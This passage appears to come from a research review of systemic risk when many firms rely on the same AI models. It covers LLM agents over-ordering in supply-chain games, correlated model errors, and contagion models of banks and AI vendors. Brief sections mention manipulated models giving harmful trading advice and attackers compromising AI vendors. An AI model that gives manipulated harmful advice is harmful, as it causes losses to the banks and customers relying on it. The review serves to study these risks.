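Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing companies within one game, but researchers detect agent bullwhip by replaying the same game many times and measuring how much each company's order in a given week varies between replays. It occurs if this variance grows from the retailer towards the factory, or from week to week at the same company. Both happened in Qwen's games. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between replays, while the distributor's and factory's differed widely. A slightly larger early order changes a company's stock a few weeks later, which changes its next order,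 and its supplier then has to react. The differences remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused them.

A common way to reduce a model's randomness is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the results still varied about as much from game to game. They conclude that the model has no settled rule for managing stock, so extra answers repeat the same misjudgements, such as over-reacting to a backlog.

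A spending limit worked better. When the agents could spend no more than twice total customer demand, Qwen's average cost fell by 22%, the cost of its most expensive game fell by 45%, and the variation between games fell from 26% to 12%. The limit blocks panic orders without improving the agents' judgement. In another test in the paper, a budget limit reduced Qwen's average cost by only 3%, so the benefit probably depends on how managers set the limit. A limit strict enough to stop panic orders might also block sensible orders during a real shortage.

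Further training helped most. The model played many games with random demand, and the training reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than in other games of the same batch. This worked when all four companies shared one model trained on the experience of all of them. When each company trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The most reliable chain was therefore one in which every company used the same model. Independent companies may refuse to pool their data, but those that do would make their chain more reliable while exposing every company in it to the same model's errors.

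### Same-model teams, fires and typhoons

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, also filled all four roles with AI agents. They tested two DeepSeek and two GPT teams, each in 32 games of 20 weeks. All four teams produced a bullwhip effect, with order variance rising 74% to 82% along the chain. Yet the AI teams seemed far steadier than people. Average order variance was between 29 and 58 for the AI teams, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 for human teams at two universities.

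The medians are closer than the averages, at 12 to 23 for the AI teams and 20 to 31 for the humans. A typical human team was only a little more erratic than a typical AI team, and a few people who placed very large orders account for most of the difference in the averages. Long and colleagues compared AI teams with replays of the same teams, so agents can be unreliable by that standard and still be steadier than people.

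*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, including the beer game, with models such as GPT-4. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of human answers or their extremes. A simulation that uses language models to stand in for human managers would therefore probably underestimate tail risk.

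In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had three small models run a supply chain in which a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. Orders varied more than customer demand, with 7 to 25 times its variance at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. The agents often ordered nothing until their stock ran down, then bought in bulk, although frequent orders cost nothing extra. A textbook ordering rule also amplified the variance, by about 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier.

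Amar then replayed the games and got different results. In one set, the fire made the orders of GPT-6 Luna's factory about six times as variable, and in the other it made almost no difference. In one game, the supplier's bullwhip ratio went from 8 to 134 on replay, although Amar had changed nothing. Three games per condition are too few to show how the fire affects any particular model.

The experiment included some accidental AI outages. When a model hit its provider's request limit or used up its allowance before answering, the program recorded the company's order as zero. This happened in 22 of one model's 288 decisions in the first round and inflated the measured swings. A real purchasing system would have the same problem if it treated a missing answer from its AI as an order of zero.

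Joo and colleagues studied a disruption that agents are warned about in advance. In their version, a port lies between an importer and an overseas factory, and a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing it for three days. The agents receive a warning on day 11. On day 15 the stated probability rises to 70% or falls to 30%, and on day 17 the port either closes or stays open. Three days without deliveries would leave the importer 12 units short, so the expected shortage is 6 units under the first warning. Of the simple responses tested, the best was for only the importer to add half the expected shortage to its stock, which lowered the chain's cost by about 1%.

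The table compares four current models with a simple rule under which the importer adds the whole expected shortage. The figures for extra units are for cases where the storm turned towards the port.

| Ordering by | Cost in normal weather, compared with the rule | Extra units ordered after the warning | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | – | 14.0 | −0.3% |
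| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 12.5 | +2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 25.7 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 46.8 | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33.1 | +16% |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but the warning raised the costs of Opus and Sonnet under all ten patterns of customer demand. In the three chains that over-reacted, retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port does not supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, this drained the importer's stock. Sonnet also ordered more while the port was closed, although nothing could arrive. When deciding how much to order, it counted at most 27% of the goods already on order, a smaller share than Sterman's human players did. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably lower any AI chain's cost.

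In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every company. AI agents therefore do not always produce a bullwhip effect, but a supply chain with stable orders in normal weather can still over-react to a warning.

### Random errors and shared errors

These mistakes affect an economy more when rival firms make them together. Suppose 100 importers each need 100 containers, and each misjudges its order by about 10. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about 100 containers, or 1%. If all of the importers order 10 too many, the total is off by 1,000, or 10%.

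Averaging over the hundred hospitals with a shared fault reduced variance only as much as averaging over nine independent ones, and the same limit applies to AI agents with correlated errors. However many agents there are, the variance of their average error cannot fall below the variance of one agent's error times the average correlation between agents' errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, in which this floor was about half the variance of a single model's error. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, but being from the same company made no clear difference to how correlated two models' errors were.

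The replays by Long, Jiang and Amar measure random error. If 100 independent chains each had costs that varied by 45%, as GPT-5 mini's did, their total cost would vary by only 4.5%. An individual company could still have very high costs, and the errors would still raise the average cost, but most chains would rarely have unusually high costs at the same time.

In the typhoon experiment, Sol, Opus and Sonnet were all biased toward ordering more than the simple rule, and did so under all ten demand patterns. A hundred importers using one of these models would therefore probably all over-order in the same week, after the same public warning. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found another bias of this kind in bargaining over supplies. Buyers received 53% to 91% of the joint gain from a deal when Qwen models negotiated, but only 38% to 42% when OpenAI's models did. Suppliers can learn to expect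 a constant bias like this, but a bias that appears only during a rare event, such as a typhoon, is harder to discover in advance.

### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from several companies would protect the economy if the models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Another set of 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one Google model and one from the company Writer. Yet the two gave the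 same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, so a firm would have gained almost nothing by using one as a backup for the other.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

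Adding copies of the same model helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. On average, all three overestimated the probability of an event by 7 to 14 percentage points.

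The 0.77 may overstate how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any such measurement depends on what the researcher expects independent models to do, and on which models and questions the test includes. People may also give the same wrong answer to a misleading question.

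This objection matters for whether AI makes firms more alike than they already were under human managers, but less for estimating the damage, because a hundred firms that make the same mistake cause the same shortage whatever the reason.

Some combinations of models are safer than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for writing differently gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but a firm could use the method to compare backup models before buying one.

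### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out the theory in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because the rule's failures affect all of them at once.

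Suppose 100 buyers each choose a supplier. Their own staff choose a bad one 15% of the time, independently of each other. A shared AI tool chooses a bad one 10% of the time, but gives every buyer the same advice. The tool lowers each buyer's risk and cuts the average number of bad choices from 15 to 10, but its mistakes affect all 100 buyers at once. If the harm grows with the square of the number of buyers with bad suppliers, because they can no longer help each other, the tool causes about four times as much harm on average as the staff do.

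Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. In procurement, a small supplier that the models underrate could lose most of its possible customers in the same way. The comparison with random selection is harsh, though, because all the firms used the same job description and some applicants would have been a poor fit for every firm.

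The theory also has critics, including one of its founders. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere. Other work cited by Kim and colleagues suggests that applicants can gain on average, because those who get offers get more of them and can choose.

### Many buyers on one model

None of these experiments has tested many rival supply chains that run on the same model and compete for the same suppliers. In the beer game, the four agents are each other's customers, so their errors build up along the chain, but the game has no competing chain that could make the same mistake.

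The closest test used computer servers instead of a supply chain. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent in a group of 16 one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B two. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A, the ten it rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents could not see these counts, they finished their jobs sooner.

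In another test, nine agents with unfinished jobs saw a record showing that server A, one of two servers, was working again after an outage. Together, the servers could have completed eight of the nine jobs. But in all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew A could recover, every agent chose A, and each group completed only six jobs. The same could happen with two drug wholesalers if hospitals rushed to the first one that reported new stock.

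Ezaki and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they gave each agent in a group a different number, with no instructions for using it, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out and completed more jobs than when they all got the same number. Real firms have different stocks, customers and records, so their agents may act less alike than these 16 agents did. However, in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents competed for a scarce resource, and using more varied models made overload more common. Those models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

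When many buyers over-order, the distribution of supply changes even if the total does not. Joo and colleagues describe an experiment by Cui and others in which early alerts about drug shortages more than doubled stockpiling by AI buyers, while total supply stayed about the same. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) analyses this kind of competition for supply mathematically. In one example, a supplier loses capacity, and a customer places inflated orders with a second, undisrupted supplier. Demand on the second supplier rises from 20 units to 30, but it can deliver only 22.5, so another customer, who never bought from the first supplier, receives 7.5 units instead of 10. A hospital that uses no AI could lose supplies in the same way when AI buyers over-order.

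The typhoon experiment can also represent the extreme case in which every importer using a port places identical orders. The experiment's port carries only one chain's cargo, so extra orders after the closure lengthen that chain's own queue. A port a hundred times as large would behave the same way if it served a hundred importers with identical orders. If the importers used different models, a firm that over-ordered would face a shorter queue itself but would delay its more cautious rivals.

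### From the game to real procurement

The choice of comparison strongly affects how good the agents look. Long and colleagues compared them with students and cite research showing that experienced managers do about as well as students in the beer game. But many companies use a formula to help them decide what to order. In the typhoon experiment, a simple formula beat all four AI chains in normal weather, and in Amar's experiment, the scripted rules earned more than the AI chains in five of six comparisons. An 80% saving over students is therefore weak evidence of what a company with ordinary inventory software would gain.

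The games also leave out most of what a purchasing department does. They have one product and usually one supplier at each stage, with no prices to negotiate, no contracts and no manager who might question an order for 500 cases. Alternative suppliers and human checks would stop some of the worst orders. But real supply chains have longer delays, and real suppliers run out of capacity, unlike the factory in the typhoon experiment. Both differences could make over-ordering more harmful.

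Results for particular models also go out of date quickly. In Long and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 70%. Joo and colleagues' more recent typhoon tests suggest that newer models still over-react, but the four models differed widely, and the tests used only one wording of the instructions. Companies have barely begun to use such agents. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), the first commercial agents that find freight carriers appeared in 2026.

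The agents' measured ordering behaviour is probably more useful than the cost figures. A modeller simulating a port closure could replace guesses about importers with what Joo and colleagues recorded, such as how much an agent adds to its order after a warning and how much of its incoming stock it counts. Sonnet counted at most 27% of that stock and Terra 69% to 90%, so the modeller would also need to know which AI model each importer uses. A map of payments between firms does not show this.

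## Models of financial contagion through shared AI

Researchers have modelled correlated adoption more directly in finance than in any other critical sector, mostly by adding AI to older models of how bank failures spread. A record of which banks use which AI model is also beginning to exist, though nobody keeps a public list for importers. Banks in the European Union now report to supervisors which outside technology firms they depend on, and supervisors also collect data on how much large banks lend to each other.

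### How one failure brings down other banks

A contagion model represents each bank by its capital and its loans to other banks. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, and it absorbs losses first. When a bank's losses reach its capital, the bank fails and stops repaying its lenders. Those lenders' losses may then use up their own capital. The model adds up the losses from each round of failures and checks every bank again until no more banks fail.

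Suppose bank A fails and repays nothing. The table gives the other banks' capital and loans in billions of pounds.

| Bank | Capital | Lent to A | Lent to B | Lent to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | – |
| D | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

B loses 5 and fails. C loses only 2 at first, but B's failure costs it another 3, so C fails in the next round. D loses 3 in total and survives.

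The result depends on how much of its debt a failed bank repays. If lenders recover slightly more than 20% of each loan, B survives and only A fails, but if they recover slightly less, three of the four banks fail.

An AI error that is too small to make any bank fail can still allow one bank's failure to spread to others. Suppose lenders recover 30% of their loans to a failed bank, and a faulty credit model used by B, C and D costs each of them 1. Neither the error nor A's failure would by itself make B, C or D fail. If both happen, B loses 3.5 on its loan to A but has only 3 of capital left after the error, so it fails, and then C fails too.

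In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) calls a cyberattack that coincides with market stress a double coincidence. An attack that would be an expensive operational problem on a calm day could have deepened a crisis on 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash at the start of the pandemic. A model that adds an AI fault to an otherwise healthy banking system will therefore tend to understate the worst case.

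### Trading advice and the UK's settlement system

British banks make large payments to each other through the Bank of England's Real Time Gross Settlement system, which settles each payment individually and immediately. A bank with £2 billion in its account can pay out £10 billion in a day because money keeps arriving from other banks. If many banks hold back payments at the same time, each waits for money that the others are not sending, and payments can stop even though every bank is solvent.

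An August 2026 study of this system combined a hazard analysis, a contagion model, and tests of the trading advice that language models give, including when someone has manipulated them. In the simulations, more banks failed when AI adoption was widespread or concentrated.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis, to algorithms in public agencies. Analysts first agree with the people affected on which losses to prevent. They then map who controls what, look for unsafe actions, and work out how each could lead to a loss. In a settlement system, the loss might be payments left unmade at the end of the day, and the unsafe action might be an AI tool advising many banks to hold on to their cash.

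Analysts who start from losses don't need a complete list of an AI model's faults, though they can still overlook a route to a loss. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft, assumes that they can specify the possible failures in advance. General-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for that.

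Tests can measure how often a manipulated AI model gives harmful advice, but a contagion model also needs an estimate of how much capital banks lose by following it. Suppose the AI model gives harmful advice in 40% of tests. If traders follow half of that advice and each bad trade costs 5% of the bank's capital, the average loss is 1% of capital. If they follow a twentieth of it and each bad trade costs 1%, the average loss is 0.02%, one-fiftieth as much.

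The study's finding that wider AI use leads to more bank failures is more reliable than its figures for how many banks fail. When more banks use AI, more of them lose capital in the same episode, and weakened banks fail more easily. Almost any contagion model in which AI errors cause losses would show this.

Cash management may be a better subject for such tests than trading, because a bank's cash managers decide when to send payments. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2026) examines how far generative AI can help with intraday cash management. A modeller could put the timing of an AI's payments into a settlement simulation without first estimating a trading loss.

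### A break-in at an AI vendor

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates attackers who compromise a company that sells AI to banks. The invented network has 60 vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 links between vendors and the banks they serve, and 1,400 loans between banks. Leytes chose its distributions to resemble published patterns, in which a few vendors and banks are far larger than the rest.

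Every simulated day, each compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting any other vendor that shares a bank with it, and an 18% chance of recovering. Banks that use a compromised vendor can become impaired, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance is higher for banks that rely more on AI. Once a bank's impairment passes a threshold, the banks that lent to it suffer a loss:

loss to a lender = size of the loan × share lost in a default × borrower's impairment

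A lender defaults when these losses exceed a fixed fraction of its capital. The fraction is below one to allow for fire sales, in which troubled banks sell assets quickly and push down prices for everyone else. The table shows average results by the importance of the vendor that the attackers compromise first.

| First vendor | Vendors compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Loss |
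|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle tier | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Bottom tier | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The top-tier loss, about a quarter of all the capital in the simulated banking system, depends heavily on how the attack spreads between vendors. The simulated attack starts with a break-in at one vendor and ends up compromising most of the industry. By Leytes's formula, a compromised vendor infects about 23 others before it recovers, if none of them has been infected yet. Even if every vendor recovered after a single day, each would infect about four others. Real attacks can pass between software companies, for example through a shared component, but having a customer in common is rarely enough.

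The loss formula is harder to defend. When a bank's fraud checks fail, the bank loses money to fraud and goes on repaying its debts. In the model, the impaired bank loses none of its own capital, but its lenders lose money as if it had defaulted on part of its debt. A bank can therefore fail because it lent to a solvent bank. Leytes also gives an outage, a corrupted model and a data theft the same effect on banks, although an outage is obvious within minutes and a corrupted model might go unnoticed for weeks.

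Comparisons within the model are more informative than its dollar figures, which Leytes warns against reading as forecasts. When vendors take twice as long to repair their systems, the average loss rises by 45%. Halving the number of loans between banks lowers the threshold for the worst 5% of losses by 22%, while increasing the number by 50% raises the threshold by 31%. Simultaneous break-ins at ten minor vendors impair only about 27 banks and cost almost nothing.

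Leytes therefore recommends binding repair deadlines for the most important vendors. The model leaves out the risk that a hurried update can break a working system. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026) lists this risk among the difficulties that more capable AI attackers create for banks.

The invented network may understate vendor concentration. Its largest vendor serves 194 banks but has only 8% of the links, so the top three have at most 24%. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which the three most common model providers made up 44% of those that firms named. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Leytes's vendors also include data suppliers and hosting companies.

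Leytes also trained an early-warning program to identify vendors whose compromise would cause a cascade. Given one dangerous vendor and one harmless one, it ranks the dangerous one higher 82% of the time, compared with 80% for a standard method. Leytes generated the incident records for this test with a formula that uses incident severity, vendor importance and repair time. The program receives the same three facts, so this result is mainly evidence that it can recover a pattern Leytes put into the data.

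### The risk that more agents cannot remove

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out mathematically what happens when many AI agents share one foundation model, the large general model on which developers build their products. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Each agent's harm has a shared part and a part of its own:

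harm from one agent = shared shock + its own errors

The shared shock strikes with probability p and costs M per agent, while the agents' own errors are independent and cost μ on average. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent on those days approaches:

expected shortfall = M × p ÷ 0.01 + μ

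Suppose many banks each run one agent. The agents' own errors cost a bank £10,000 a day on average, and a shared fault costs every bank £1 million on 0.1% of days. The average daily loss is £11,000 per bank, but the average over the worst 1% of days is £110,000. Without the shared fault, the worst-day average would fall to £10,000 as the number of banks grew, but with the fault it never falls below £110,000.

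Adding a second foundation model reduces only the most extreme losses. If half of the banks move to another model with equally frequent faults of its own, shared faults happen twice as often and each does half the damage. The average loss over the worst 1% of days stays at £110,000, but the average over the worst 0.1% falls from about £1 million to about £510,000. A supervisor who looked only at the worst 1% of days would see no reason to encourage a second supplier.

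Agents that react to each other can also create risk. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to its own, which multiplies average harm by 1/(1 − λ). When λ is one half, average harm doubles. If there is no shared fault and λ is constant, losses are larger but no less predictable, because the agents' own errors average out before the multiplier applies.

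But λ may rise under stress, when agents have less time and copy each other more. Suppose it is 0.2 on normal days and 0.8 on the 1% of days when markets are in trouble. Average harm is then four times as high on those days as on normal days, even if every bank uses a different model. Nagaraj and Lee show that separating the agents into many groups removes this risk, provided that each group comes under stress independently. Market crises tend to reach all groups at once, so separation would help least during a crisis.

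Faults can also pass from agent to agent. Suppose each agent is linked to ten others on average, and a fault crosses each link with the same probability. The spread then depends on the average number of agents each faulty agent infects.

| Chance of crossing a link | Agents infected by each faulty agent | Share of agents a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8 | no large outbreak |
| 12% | 1.2 | 31% |
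| 15% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 80% |

Using different models lowers the chance that a fault crosses a link, so a modest increase in variety can prevent a large outbreak. Dividing the agents into five isolated groups limits an outbreak to a fifth of its size, but only if it starts in only one group. An attacker could strike all five. Attackers have more reason to do so when many firms use the same model, because the reward grows with the number of victims while the effort needed to find a weakness stays about the same.

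Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk from irreversible harm, and that only prevention or less dependence on one model can. This follows largely from their definition of monitoring as something that acts after the harmful action. A bank that delays large payments for an hour so that someone can check them makes some irreversible actions reversible.

They also propose a way to compare bottom-up and aggregate estimates of risk. An analyst calculates the risk agent by agent, then predicts the same figure as well as possible from a few observable indicators. If the indicators explain 70% of the variation, the other 30% comes from something they miss, such as a supplier that many firms share. This comparison works only for dangers that have already varied in the data or that someone has put into the bottom-up model. In the earlier hundred-hospital example, a year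 of records would usually contain no trace of the shared fault.

The theorem about the shared shock holds for a shock of any size, but how much the risk matters depends entirely on M, p and λ. Nagaraj and Lee choose illustrative values for these parameters and describe calibration as the central open problem. Here too, the cost to a bank of a model's error is an assumption.

### What American bank data show

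In *The Innovation Tax*, Tatsuru Kikuchi's formula for the algorithmic coupling between two banks depends on how much their vendors overlap. The paper also studies 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025, counting a bank as an AI adopter once its official filings mentioned generative AI. Comparing adopters with similar non-adopters before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Kikuchi estimates that adoption lowered annual return on equity by 4.3 percentage points. The fall was 5.2 points at smaller banks and 1.3 at larger ones, the opposite of what Kikuchi had predicted. Kikuchi suggests that returns fell because banks pay for software, staff and integration before they see any benefit.

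A fall of this size is hard to attribute to AI alone. American banks typically earn a return on equity of around 10%, and few had rebuilt much of their business around AI by 2025. Interest rates also rose sharply in the same period and Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, which affected some banks much more than others. A bank can also mention AI in a filing without using it much.

The evidence on systemic risk is even more indirect. Kikuchi estimates that a bank's return rises by 0.68 points when all banks of similar size adopt AI, and by 3.1 points among large banks. Kikuchi takes this as a sign that banks are becoming coupled, so that one technical failure could hit many of them together. But the links in the analysis measure similarity of size, not loans or shared vendors. Banks of similar size might do well at the same time because they have similar customers, and rising profits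 are weak evidence about whether banks would fail together.

Analysts can also use past crises as a starting point for estimating the missing loss figures. Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) bases four scenarios on real events, including the run on Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the July 2024 outage that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. These events give realistic sizes for a shock, but analysts still have to judge how much faster or larger AI would make it.

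### How AI could steady the system

The contagion models include the harm from AI errors but not the benefits of AI, which could make banks safer. Suppose each bank in the example lost £20,000 a day to ordinary errors and fraud before adopting AI, and AI cuts this to £10,000. Even with the shared fault, each bank's average loss falls to £11,000 a day. If the banks keep the savings as capital, they can also absorb larger shocks. In the four-bank example, one extra unit of capital each would let B and C survive A's failure as long as A repaid anything. However, each bank's average loss over the worst 1% of days would still rise from about £20,000 to £110,000.

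In simulations by the ECB, AI investors decided whether to take their money out of a fund, and their tendency to withdraw together depended on how they worked. Some were programs that learn by trial and error, as many trading algorithms do, and others were language models. According to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*, some of the learning programs behaved much like customers in a bank run, partly because past losses had taught them to avoid risk. The language models acted together less. Even with identical instructions, they often formed different expectations about the market, particularly when economic conditions were moderately uncertain.

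Disagreement of this kind protects a fund, since a run needs many investors to leave at once. It also makes the investors harder to predict, which the ECB's researchers regard as a possible source of instability. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested several language models in three simplified financial settings where participants do better if they coordinate. Agents that were only trying to protect themselves repeatedly caused collective failures, including with models from different families. This is compatible with the ECB finding, because agents can disagree about the market and still withdraw in large enough numbers to make a fund fail.

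*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses a simplified agent-based model to argue that AI agents' effect on financial stability depends less on how intelligent they are than on how varied they are, how tightly their decisions connect to trades, and how many share the same infrastructure. Gong expects most financial AI to remain under human supervision in the near term. If so, people will stop some bad advice before it causes losses, provided they don't approve it automatically. Gong's empirical work covers only how share prices reacted to news about AI agents, so it does not test the main argument.

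Regulators could also limit the damage without restricting AI. The ESRB (2025) calls for adjusted capital and liquidity requirements and stronger circuit breakers, which pause trading after sudden price moves. The Bank of England is running simulations that focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026), and by October it was considering a stress test of AI's effects (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November its Financial Policy Committee examined how agents that respond to similar information could amplify market swings (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Regulators could use a stress test to collect numbers that the models lack, such as how often each bank's staff override its AI, how large a trade the AI can make without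 approval, and how long the bank could work without it.

### From banks to hospitals and freight

The same kind of model could describe other sectors. One of Nagaraj and Lee's applications is a group of clinical triage agents, and their formula for a shared shock holds for any measure of harm that can be added up. The parts of a contagion model also have counterparts outside finance, though the data come from different sources.

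| Part of the model | Banks | Hospitals | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Loans between banks | Patients sent to other hospitals | Cargo passed between carriers and terminals |
| Buffer | Capital | Spare beds and staff | Spare vehicles, crane time and stock |
| Direct effect of an AI fault | Money lost | Fewer patients treated per hour | Fewer loads planned per hour |
| Evidence on shared AI | Vendor reports to supervisors | Software contracts | Software contracts |

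Copying the rules for bank failure would exaggerate the damage, however, because an overfull hospital turns away only its surplus patients. Suppose hospital A closes its emergency department, and its 40 patients a day go to B and C in equal numbers. B can take 15 extra patients a day and C can take 30. Under the bank rule, B fails because its 20 new patients exceed its spare capacity. Its own 100 daily patients then go to C as well, and C fails too. In reality, B would take 15 of the 20 and send the other five to C, which would receive 25 in all and cope.

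Recovery also differs, because banks in contagion models stay failed, while a hospital can reopen the next morning and a port can clear its backlog once the AI tool is working again. A central bank can lend to a bank within hours, but nobody can supply a region with two hundred trained nurses that quickly. A hospital model therefore needs the queues from the earlier ward simulations, with patients moving between sites as each one fills up. A freight model would need the same, plus the stock that customers hold, because a three-day delay does not harm a shop with a week's supply.

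Data on shared software would be the hardest to collect. Hospitals' contracts often don't name the AI model or cloud service behind a tool, so regional authorities would have to ask the vendors. The direct effect of a fault, which the banking models take as an assumption, is easier to measure. A hospital could switch off its patient-sorting tool for a few well-staffed shifts a year and count how many patients the nurses sort per hour. A haulier could run a similar test on its route planning. Repeating the tests would also show whether staff were losing the skills they need in an outage.

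## Shared suppliers and outages in systems already in use

Researchers have barely begun to measure two inputs to the financial models: how many institutions rely on the same AI supplier, and how much they lose when it fails. Surveys now give a rough idea of how many share a supplier, mostly for financial firms. Evidence on losses comes mainly from outages that AI did not cause.

### Who supplies AI to financial firms

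The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed the use of AI in British finance four times. In the third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17%. In the fourth, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that matter most to firms, as Wraight reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The two shares are not directly comparable, because the later one covers only the most important systems rather than every use of AI.

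凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2026 survey, reports that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms listed for cloud services and computing power. It also reports that 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe. These figures are self-reported and come from about 100 firms. Even if those firms were a random sample, the true share with a deep understanding could be anywhere from 16% to 33%.

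A count of relationships is also a poor measure of dependence. A bank that rents computers to test a new website counts the same as a bank that runs all its payments on rented computers. A supplier with a modest share of relationships could therefore be the most dangerous one to lose.

In the same survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. While people still approve the decisions, they can catch some of the mistakes that the firms' AI models share, but their approval doesn't help when the service stops. For now, British finance is probably more exposed to a supplier's outage than to many AI systems making the same bad trade.

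In an international survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of responding financial firms use OpenAI's models, 57% use Google's, 35% use Anthropic's and 15% use those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The shares add up to 183%, so the average firm uses nearly two of these four suppliers. More than 80% of firms use the three largest cloud companies.

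A second supplier reduces a bank's risk of outages only if either supplier's model can take over the other's job. If each supplier is down on 1% of days, a bank that uses one for fraud checks and the other for customer letters has a problem on nearly 2% of days. The survey figures don't show how many banks have arranged such a backup.

Supervisors and the firms they oversee share some suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators said they use OpenAI's models. A supervisor who checks a bank's risk calculations with the model that helped produce them may miss the same errors as the bank.

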